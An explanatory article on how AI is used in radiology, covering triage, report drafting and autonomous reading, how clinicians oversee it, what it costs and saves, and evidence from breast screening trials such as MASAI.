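# Keeping radiologists and clinicians in the loop when AI cuts the cost and delay of medical decisions

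## What AI does in medical decisions and where the clinician stands

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses and sometimes treats disease using images from X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-rays) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). *Reading* a scan means interpreting it and recording what it shows, and radiologists are doctors who have trained for several extra years to do this. Hospitals and screening programmes now use artificial intelligence at many points in this work. Most of it is software trained on large collections of past images, and other doctors use related programs to help with diagnosis and treatment. Hospitals hope AI will make decisions faster and cheaper, but in nearly all cases they still have a clinician check the output, which also takes time.

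### From request to report

A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and requests a CT scan. Someone in the radiology department confirms that the request makes sense, a radiographer runs the scanner, and the images join a queue. A radiologist eventually opens them, compares them with older scans, writes a report and signs it. The emergency doctor acts on the report.

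AI can be used at almost every step of a medical decision. Inside the scanner, it sharpens images. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania whom Eadicicco interviewed for *This job has become the ultimate case study*, values this most for MRI, where getting good images from fewer measurements lets hospitals scan more patients per day.

*Triage* means using an AI score to decide which cases radiologists read first, or how many people read them. For example, software scores a new scan for signs of a clot and moves it up the queue if the score is high. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, describes a hospital deployment in which reports on scans that showed a clot arrived after an average of 47.6 minutes instead of 59.9. Some simulations show larger reductions. In one, the average delay for critical findings on chest X-rays fell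 from 11.2 days to 2.7. But triage doesn't give radiologists more time to read, so moving one scan up the queue pushes another down. Another simulation in the review found that the longest waits could grow unless the department guards against it. If the software misses a clot, that scan waits with the routine work.

Once the radiologist opens the scan, AI becomes *decision support*, meaning that it shows its output to a clinician, who makes the decision. It may outline a suspicious spot, measure it, compare it with last year's scan, or score the risk of cancer. It may also draft part of the report. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Rad AI product that writes the report's conclusions. The company aims to save a radiologist close to an hour per shift, though this figure is a goal rather than a measured result.

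The last step is for the software to issue the result itself. Before this step, a radiologist has signed everything. Software that can score a scan can easily be programmed to send out a "normal" result whenever the score is low enough, without anyone having looked at the scan.

### Counting the mistakes

Errors in reading medical images are easiest to see in breast screening, because programmes invite large numbers of women without symptoms and record their outcomes. Many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read the same image independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reader. If the image looks suspicious, they *recall* the woman for further tests.

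Suppose 10,000 women attend and 60 of them have breast cancer. The split below is invented for illustration.

| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No cancer | 298 | 9,642 | 9,940 |
| Total | 346 | 9,654 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test or reader identifies, here 48 of 60, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader correctly clears, here 9,642 of 9,940, or 97%. Although both rates are fairly high, only about one recalled woman in seven has cancer. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* explains that when a disease is uncommon, so many of the people tested are healthy that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them.

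*Negative predictive value* is the share of people cleared by the test who do not have the disease. Here it is 9,642 of 9,654, or 99.9%. It is the most important figure for anyone who wants software to clear people unaided, but it makes a test look better than it is. A machine that cleared all 10,000 women without opening an image would score 99.4%. The value also depends on how common the disease is, so a figure from one group of patients is a poor guide to another. If the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, worked in a clinic where 1,000 of every 10,000 women had cancer, she would miss 200 of them, and the negative predictive value would drop to 97.8%.

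On the day of screening, nobody knows about the twelve women in the "cleared" column. Some of them will later be diagnosed with *interval cancers*, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within a set period after the final round. Other interval cancers will not have been visible at screening, so the count is an imperfect record of misses. A programme that changes how it reads images this year may also wait two or three years to learn what it overlooked.

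With AI, a programme also has to pick a *threshold*, the score at which a case is handled differently, for example by two readers instead of one, or with a recall instead of a clear result. Lowering the recall threshold might find 54 of the 60 cancers instead of 48 but double the false alarms from 298 to 596. The people who run the programme have to decide whether six earlier diagnoses justify frightening 298 more women. Better software would allow fewer false alarms for the same number of cancers found, but they would still have to choose a threshold.

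### Three positions for the clinician

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that have little in common, so it helps to keep three of them apart.

In *case review* (clinician in the loop), a clinician examines each case and decides before anything takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads a chest CT on which software has circled a small lung nodule, agrees or disagrees, and signs the report. A decision that goes against the software's output is an *override*. The weakness of case review is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong.

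In *system supervision* (clinician on the loop), clinicians monitor the AI's results and can stop it, but do not examine every case. Many departments run the emergency queue this way. The tool reorders scans without approval for each change, but a lead radiologist occasionally checks how long patients with clots waited and switches the tool off if it is doing badly. A radiologist still reads every scan afterwards, so a single product can put clinicians on the loop for the order of the queue and leave them in the loop for the diagnosis. A hospital therefore has to ask separately what role clinicians have in each decision.

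*Autonomous reading* means that AI issues a result for a case that no clinician has examined. For example, a family doctor's office photographs the back of a diabetic patient's eye, and software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises them to come back in a year. If the software clears the patient, no specialist sees the photograph.

A careful hospital would combine autonomous reading with system supervision, so that the software closes each case while clinicians audit a sample and watch the totals. A hospital could also let the software run and audit nothing. When a policy calls for "human oversight" of an autonomous system, it matters a good deal which of these arrangements the phrase refers to.

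### Why hospitals want the help

Imaging is growing faster than the number of people who can read it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* draws on figures from the head of every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service. The number of consultant radiologists, the senior grade, rose by 4.3% in a year, while complex imaging in England, mainly CT and MRI, rose by 9%. The College puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030. In 2024/25, more than a million studies missed the 28-day target for a report. Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside reading companies, overtime and temporary doctors, enough to pay the salaries of about 3,000 consultants.

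The 32% shortfall figure deserves some caution because the College represents radiologists, campaigns for more of them, and has changed how it calculates the shortfall over the years. The figures for growth in scans come from NHS England. Not all of that growth reflects more illness. CT scans ordered from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24 while attendances per head stayed flat, and the College itself suspects that doctors order many scans in place of an examination or a senior opinion.

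American patients wait hours for scans to be interpreted, while British patients may wait weeks, but the American waits are getting longer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* covers a study of 2.6 million scans of patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The average time from scan to interpretation rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 in 2023, and for CT it more than quadrupled. An update covered by Imaging Technology News (2026) found a further 27% rise for outpatients in 2024, which would put the average near six hours if the two samples are comparable. It is still unclear whether the longer waits harm patients, and the researchers recommend studying this, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*.

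The United States is training more radiologists, but the number per person has risen only slightly. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that American hospitals increased the number of training positions by a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. The number of practising radiologists grew from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, or from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* reports that the share of radiologists leaving each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and projects that the shortage will stay about the same if nobody acts.

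### How far AI has spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted 1,430 records on the list up to December 2025, including 331 from 2025. The agency's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430, or 76.5%. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 by June 2026, with radiology at 76.2%.

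These figures don't measure use, though they get quoted as if they did. A listing shows only that a company may sell the device. A new version of an old product can get its own record, and Alshahrani counts 1,195 distinct devices after merging duplicates. A quarter of the records are for scanners and other imaging machines with some AI inside.

FDA authorisation shows little about how a radiology AI device works when a doctor uses it. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices that were authorised by June 2024 and had public documents. Companies had tested 8% of them with a human in the loop and 5% prospectively, meaning on new cases as they arose rather than on stored ones.

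The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The commonly cited figure of 81% adds these two groups together. The survey labels it "awareness or use", but the Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents it as the share of US physicians who use AI in their practices. Physicians mostly use AI for paperwork and looking things up. 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care, and 28% to document visits and billing. Only 17% use it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

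British radiology departments are further along. Three-quarters of them use AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' census: 58% for interpreting images, 41% for acquiring them, 26% for prioritising the queue and 11% for drafting reports. Among departments that use AI for interpretation, 13% said it had reduced their workload so far, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest noticed no change. Some of these tools were new when the heads of department answered, so their benefits may come later. But one radiologist described a problem that may persist, reporting that AI slows the reading of acute stroke scans because radiologists must check every output and, when it is wrong, as it often is, explain the error in writing.

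### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that "it might be ten".

Hinton's ten-year deadline has passed. He was partly right about reading images, and that part came true early. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But he was wrong about jobs. The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than a decade ago, as the economist Christoph Herpfer estimates in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, and had 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026. Average pay reached $571,000 in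 2025. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

Herpfer's explanation is that reading scans is one task among many, and doctors who save time on it spend that time on the others. This fits the British census, where consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans. Rising demand accounts for the rest.

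Payment rules are a further reason the forecast failed, and they make its failure weaker evidence than it looks. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. A hospital that wanted to try replacing radiologists could not have billed them for those scans. The growth in radiologists therefore shows that demand outran supply while physicians had to do the final read, but not how patients would have fared without that rule. Some managers would now like to relax it, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes one of them, the head of New York City's public hospitals.

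The rule that a human must examine every woman limits how many readings AI can save. For the 10,000 women, double reading takes 20,000 readings, plus a few to settle disagreements. If AI replaces the second reader, 10,000 remain, and under the rule that number cannot go lower, however good the software becomes. If AI instead clears the 6,000 women with the lowest scores by itself and one radiologist reads the other 4,000, there are four-fifths fewer readings than with double reading. But if any of the 60 cancers is among the 6,000, no radiologist will have looked for it.

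Radiologists usually read an ordinary hospital scan only once, so AI cannot reduce the number of readings if a human must examine every scan. It can only save minutes on each reading, and a radiologist who rushes the check to save more time is less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

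## Working out how much time and money AI saves

A hospital can work out before it buys AI roughly whether the software will pay for itself. It needs to know how long its staff take over each scan, what an hour of their time costs, and how many scans the software would affect. The account looks like this:

> Net saving = (hours saved on scans that people still read + hours saved on scans that people no longer read) × staff cost per hour − licence − integration − time spent on false alarms − extra follow-up tests

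Integration includes connecting the software to the systems that hold the hospital's images and reports, as well as security, staff training and testing on local scans. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, complains in *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, that economic models largely ignore the cost of this work.

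### A worked example

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 radiographs (ordinary X-ray images) a year and a radiologist spends two minutes reading each, for a total of 3,333 hours. If AI drafts the reports and cuts reading time by 15%, the hospital saves 500 hours. If AI instead finalizes the reports for 30% of the radiographs without a radiologist reading them, the hospital saves 1,000 hours. The figures below are also illustrative.

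| | AI drafts every report | AI closes 30% of X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 500 | 1,000 |
| Value at €80 an hour | €40,000 | €80,000 |
| Integration | −€10,000 | −€10,000 |
| 3,000 false alarms, one minute each | −€4,000 | −€4,000 |
| 60 extra CT scans at €100 | −€6,000 | −€6,000 |
| Left over to pay for the licence | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Result if the licence costs €0.10 per X-ray | +€10,000 | +€50,000 |
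| Result at €0.50 | −€30,000 | +€10,000 |
| Result at €1.00 | −€80,000 | −€40,000 |

The hospital loses money on drafting once the fee passes 20 cents per X-ray, and on closing cases once it passes 60 cents. Doing both would save 1,350 hours rather than 1,500, because drafts only help with the 70,000 X-rays that somebody still reads. The right-hand column also makes the software look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of any disease missed in the 30,000 X-rays that nobody opened.

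The result depends heavily on how fast the hospital's radiologists already are. If they spent one minute on each X-ray instead of two, drafting would save only €20,000 of their time. The other costs would use up that saving, so the hospital would break even only if the software were free.

Savings also depend on the hospital's size. A hospital with 20,000 X-rays a year would save 200 hours, or €16,000, by letting AI close 30% of them. The cost of false alarms and follow-up scans falls with the number of X-rays, to €2,000, but integration may still cost €10,000. That leaves €4,000 for the licence, or 20 cents per X-ray, compared with the 60 cents the larger hospital could afford.

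### AI-drafted reports

The 15% in the example is close to what Northwestern Medicine, a group of twelve American hospitals, measured with software it had built for itself. The software drafted a report within seconds of the X-ray, and the radiologist corrected it much as she would a trainee's. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists read using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had read shortly before they started using the software. The average time per report fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, or by 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the software showed no change over the same period.

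The quality of the reports does not seem to have dropped. Other radiologists rated 800 of them without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. The hospitals later added corrections to 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

The size of the saving is less certain. The margin of error runs from about 8 to about 51 seconds per X-ray. Radiologists selected the draft themselves instead of being assigned one at random, and may have done so more often for easy X-rays. The paper also reports a total saving of just over 63 hours, or 19 seconds per X-ray rather than 29. One possible reason is that the 29-second figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between radiologists, while the total is unadjusted. A hospital predicting its own total should probably use the lower figure, which would mean saving a little over 500 hours on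 100,000 X-rays.

The same group has since tried drafts for CT. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* previews a conference talk on 52,230 CT studies in which reporting became nearly a quarter more efficient. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a South Korean test with five radiologists and 758 chest X-rays, in which drafts saved 14 seconds per image.

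Averages like these hide large differences between readers. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* timed three radiologists with and without AI drafts. With the drafts, one was 27% faster, another was 11% faster, and the third was 9% slower. Only the first result was clearly more than chance, and three readers are too few to show how common each response is. But a hospital could easily run the same test on its own radiologists before signing a contract.

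Drafts may also improve report quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists either edited an AI draft or wrote the report themselves. Their reports had an average quality score of 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. A senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital issued it, so the hospital still paid for two people's time.

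Reporting is only part of a radiologist's job, which limits what AI drafts can save. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Jeff Chang, co-founder of the reporting software company Rad AI, says reporting has taken up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the Royal College of Radiologists' census gives a lower figure of 48% for British consultants. If the census is right, cutting all reporting time by 15% would free about 7% of a consultant's week.

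Faster reporting does not necessarily mean that patients get treatment sooner. Huang and colleagues timed how long radiologists spent on each report, and a scan can still wait days before anyone starts its report, even if that report takes 29 seconds less to write. AI drafting could shorten the wait if radiologists used the time saved to read more scans, but the study did not test this.

Rad AI's main product writes a report's conclusions from what the radiologist has already dictated, whereas Northwestern's software works from the image and so does some of the reading. The regulatory status of these tools is easy to misread. In June 2026 Aidoc (2026), a company that sells imaging AI to hospitals, announced that the FDA had granted a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which drafts report text from chest X-rays. The designation is meant to speed a promising device to market but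 does not permit its sale. According to a footnote in the announcement, First Read is for investigational use only, and the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. The footnote also states that the designation covers only four life-threatening findings, although First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly. A hospital that is offered such a tool should ask which findings the FDA has authorised it for.

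### Moving urgent scans up the queue

Hospitals buy triage software so that the sickest patients wait less, since it saves no reading time. It is worth the money only if those patients are treated sooner, which a faster report does not guarantee.

The case that AI saves time and money looks strongest for stroke. In some strokes a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and brain tissue dies until doctors reopen it. Software can look for the blockage on a CT scan and alert the stroke team before a radiologist has opened the images. Siegel tells RSNA that the value is "undeniable", because faster treatment reduces disability and later costs. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a stroke team can act on a scan within minutes, so a faster alert has a good chance of leading to faster treatment. A hospital should still record the time from arrival to treatment, since the software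 will shorten the time to an alert even if treatment starts no sooner.

Huang and colleagues also used Northwestern's drafting software to search 97,651 X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The software's flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. The software found 24 of the 33 cases that mattered. Alerts might have helped patients such as one with a large pneumothorax, whom an emergency department sent home and called back six hours later. But the researchers didn't show the alerts to anyone during the study, so no patient received treatment sooner.

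LungIMPACT, a large lung cancer trial, measured the whole path from X-ray to treatment, and the result was disappointing. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. On the other days, it marked the images in the same way but left the queue unchanged.

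| Median time from X-ray to | With AI priority | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to a report clearly changed. The wait for CT looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. When the researchers counted only CT scans within two weeks of the X-ray, the median wait was eight days in both groups. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ either.

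Thirteen hours is a small part of a six-week wait. Woznitza and colleagues think hospitals lacked the capacity to follow a quicker report with a quicker CT scan and appointment. This is supported by their earlier study, in which a radiographer reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious images for CT the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer faster would probably gain more by spending on same-day CT than on reordering the queue.

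LungIMPACT can't show whether the AI's marks themselves help, because radiologists saw them on every day of the trial. Woznitza and colleagues also describe a small Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after a hospital introduced AI. But the hospital had also added a radiologist and support staff, so it's impossible to tell how much of the seven-day reduction came from the AI. The changes added £3.59 to the cost of each X-ray, or £359,000 a year for the hospital in the worked example.

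### How detection tools slow readers down

A radiologist who uses an AI detection tool has to review everything the software marks as well as read the image. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, tells Imaging Technology News that this can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are real. He believes the extra work has held back adoption of some tools, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*.

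In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. They counted 28,133 false-positive findings, some of them on the same X-ray. Dismissing these findings would take a radiologist 78 hours at ten seconds each, or 469 hours at a minute each. The higher figure is nearly all the time that drafting saved in the worked example, which had a similar number of X-rays.

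The staff who read the X-rays said they dismissed most false alarms quickly, so the true cost may be nearer the lower figure. But quick dismissal carries a risk. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the radiology report had called it normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the software and the report had both identified an abnormality. In some of the 53, the software may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear errors by the reader. Still, a department can't assume that time spent checking the software's marks is wasted.

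A false alarm costs far more if it leads to further tests. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, give prices from Linköping University Hospital, where one reading of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) costs €2.70 and recalling a woman costs €371. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, dropping one of the two readers for all of them saves €27,000. If this lowers specificity by one percentage point, the programme recalls 99 more healthy women, at a cost of about €37,000. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that specificity affected cost-effectiveness more than any other input.

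### What studies of cost have found

Very few researchers have measured whether radiology AI saves money. RSNA reports that Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg, and her colleagues reviewed 1,879 studies from nearly 15 years and found that only 1% quantified economic outcomes and met their other criteria. In a survey covered by Radiology Business' *Most organizations using AI for radiology are unsure of its ROI*, more than three-quarters of organisations that used radiology AI also had no clear figure for their financial return, though most believed the effect was positive or neutral.

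In Molwitz's review, AI tended to be worth its cost where it handled large numbers of scans, as in screening for lung cancer or tuberculosis, and where it was at least as accurate as a human reader. So did software that lets an MRI scanner handle more patients and software that checks existing CT scans for other conditions, such as weak bones. Tools that track whether patients return for follow-up scans also brought in money, because the hospital can bill for those scans. Someone else has to pay those bills, so a tool that is cost-effective for the hospital may not be for the payer.

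The same software can lose money in a small practice. Molwitz advises hospitals to run a pilot first and to prefer a fixed price to a fee for each use. But a fixed price suits a busy hospital better than a quiet one. At €50,000 a year, a hospital with 100,000 X-rays pays 50 cents for each, and one with 20,000 pays €2.50.

She also warns that models often show lower costs than real data do. Breast screening illustrates why, because small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. Lyth and colleagues modelled a programme in which AI scores every mammogram and only the 30% with the highest scores get a second human reader. This saves 0.7 of a reading per woman, worth €1.89, but the AI licence costs €1.90. Over a lifetime of screening for 1,000 women, the programme saved €20,703 on human readers and spent €20,840 on AI.

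The overall saving in the model is still €59,320, all of it from treating cancers that AI helped to find earlier. Lyth and colleagues took the higher detection rate from a Swedish trial and assumed that every extra cancer would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer. If some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them adds treatment costs instead of avoiding them, which reduces the saving.

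*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for the UK. In its model, replacing one of the two readers with AI saves £31 per woman over her lifetime, and replacing both saves £160. Adding AI while keeping both readers costs £73 more. The model includes £2.02 per screen for the licence and nearly twice that, £3.89, for computing, governance and staff oversight.

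The main reason for the difference is the price of a human reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. That is about €29 at 2023 exchange rates, or nearly eleven times the Swedish figure. At the Swedish pace of 29 women an hour, a reader who cost £25.11 per mammogram would cost £728 an hour. The British figure must therefore include much more than the time spent looking at the image, and a hospital that dropped a reader might not save the full £25.11 per mammogram.

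This matters most for the option with no human reader. Hill and Roadevin measure health in quality-adjusted life years (years in full health), and they can't rule out that AI alone would make women's health slightly worse. They value each of these years at £20,000, so the worst end of their range is a loss of about £15 per woman, which is small compared with a saving of £160. Their model ranks AI alone first because it saves so much on readers, so the ranking is only as reliable as the £25.11 figure.

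Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, compare radiologists reading every mammogram, AI reading every mammogram, and delegation, in which AI handles the low-risk mammograms and passes the rest to a radiologist. Delegation cost the least, 17.5% to 30.1% less than radiologists alone. The data came from a contest between AI developers rather than a working clinic, so the range is weak evidence of what a particular programme would save.

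AI saves the hospital money on low-risk mammograms because no radiologist has to read them. Ahsen says in The ASCO Post's *Collaborative strategy involving AI human task sharing could help minimize mammogram costs* that AI's real value comes from helping humans, not replacing them. That is true of the profession as a whole, since radiologists keep the harder cases, but AI does replace them on the low-risk mammograms.

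### Whether AI must replace radiologists to pay

One objection to all these calculations is that multiplying hours saved by an hourly wage gives real money only if the hospital stops paying for those hours. Most of a radiology department's cost is salaries, and a radiologist earns the same whether she finishes her list early or late. In the worked example, drafting at 50 cents per X-ray costs €66,000 in licence fees, integration and extra scans. If the payroll stays the same and nobody does anything useful with the 500 hours, the hospital is €66,000 worse off. On this view, AI saves money only if a department employs fewer radiologists.

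The objection holds for a fully staffed department with no backlog, but few departments are like that. Where radiologists are scarce, hospitals already pay for outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors to get scans read. A department can use the hours AI frees to buy less of this without dismissing anyone. Outside readings can also cost much more than in-house ones. Lyth and colleagues give €4.80 for an outside company to read a mammogram, compared with €2.70 in-house. The software only broke even at the in-house price, but at the outside price the 0.7 of a reading that it saves is worth €3.36, well above the €1.90 licence.

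The time AI saves has value even when it doesn't reduce any bill. If radiologists use that time to clear a backlog, patients get their results sooner, and an American hospital can bill for the additional scans. Total spending on imaging may then go up, so AI could raise costs for an insurer or a health ministry even though every hospital reports a saving.

However, the hospital has to be able to use the time saved. If AI drafting saves 15% of a two-minute reading, a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in a session gets back half an hour, but only 18 seconds at a time. Unless the department gives her a longer list, that time will be absorbed by the rest of her day's work. Savings are easier to plan around when AI removes whole readings. A screening programme that no longer needs a second reader for most women can cancel entire reading sessions or stop sending readings to an outside company.

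## Dividing breast screening work between AI and radiologists

Researchers have tested AI reading more thoroughly in breast screening than anywhere else in radiology. Programmes that use double reading can save a lot of work by dropping one of the two human readings, and a radiologist still looks at every mammogram. How many cancers they find and how many women they recall depends on where in the process they put the AI. In two of the studies below, radiologists used the same algorithm in different arrangements. One led to about one extra recall for each extra cancer found, and the other to about fifteen.

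### Five arrangements

All five change ordinary double reading, in which a woman gets a clear result if neither radiologist sees anything suspicious. Otherwise, her case usually goes to discussion.

The smallest change is for AI software to circle suspicious areas on the image for both radiologists, who settle disagreements as before. This may help them find more cancers, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

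AI can also replace the second reader. One radiologist reads the mammogram and the software scores it separately. If the radiologist finds it suspicious or the score is above a threshold, radiologists discuss the case. Otherwise, the woman gets a negative result after one human reading.

A programme can instead use the software's score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, sending low-scoring images to one and high-scoring images to two.

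When AI is an added reader, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gives a high score, the case goes to discussion even if both radiologists cleared it. This adds work, so programmes would choose it to find more cancers rather than to save radiologists' time.

In the last arrangement, a radiologist reads the mammogram unaided, and the software alerts her only if she clears an image that it scored as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to look again, and she can change her mind or dismiss it.

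Programmes can combine these approaches. The largest randomised trial used the AI score to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and also showed the readers the AI's marks.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Software called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

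The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to read the image before switching on the marks. They were also supposed to recall every woman with a score in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The interval cancers took longer to count because the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening. The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

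| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the comparison group. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group. Extra cancers account for 76 of those recalls, so there were only seven more false alarms.

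One radiologist with AI found more cancers than two without it, but the trial can't show which part of the arrangement was responsible, because the AI group had the scores, the marks and the sorting all at once. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists, making them look harder at high-risk images and dismiss more of the doubtful findings in low-risk ones. This influence is risky when the score is wrong.

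The radiologists, however, recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Recalling all of these women automatically would have caused many more false alarms.

Results may be weaker elsewhere, for several reasons. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of its sixteen radiologists were experienced, eleven of them read over 5,000 mammograms a year, and they recalled only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. They also rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so they knew which group it was. If they were keener or more careful during the AI sessions, the trial would have overstated the AI's benefit.

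### What the interval cancers show

Finding more cancers at screening is only reassuring if the programme isn't missing others. The trial's main purpose was therefore to compare interval cancers.

Nearly halving the number of readings can justify AI-supported screening even if results are no better than before. The researchers decided in advance to call it *non-inferior* if they could rule out, with the usual statistical confidence, that it led to over 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The double-reading group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the 20% margin comes to about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women.

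The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test.

The trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the same range includes 1, which would mean no difference. For every 100,000 women, the AI arrangement might prevent around 60 interval cancers or add around 30. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still turn up about four times in ten.

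Some of the publicity was less careful. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or "12 per cent fewer", which is true of the women in the trial. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, a broader claim that the trial is too small to support.

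The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. In that group, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, so they are promising but not conclusive.

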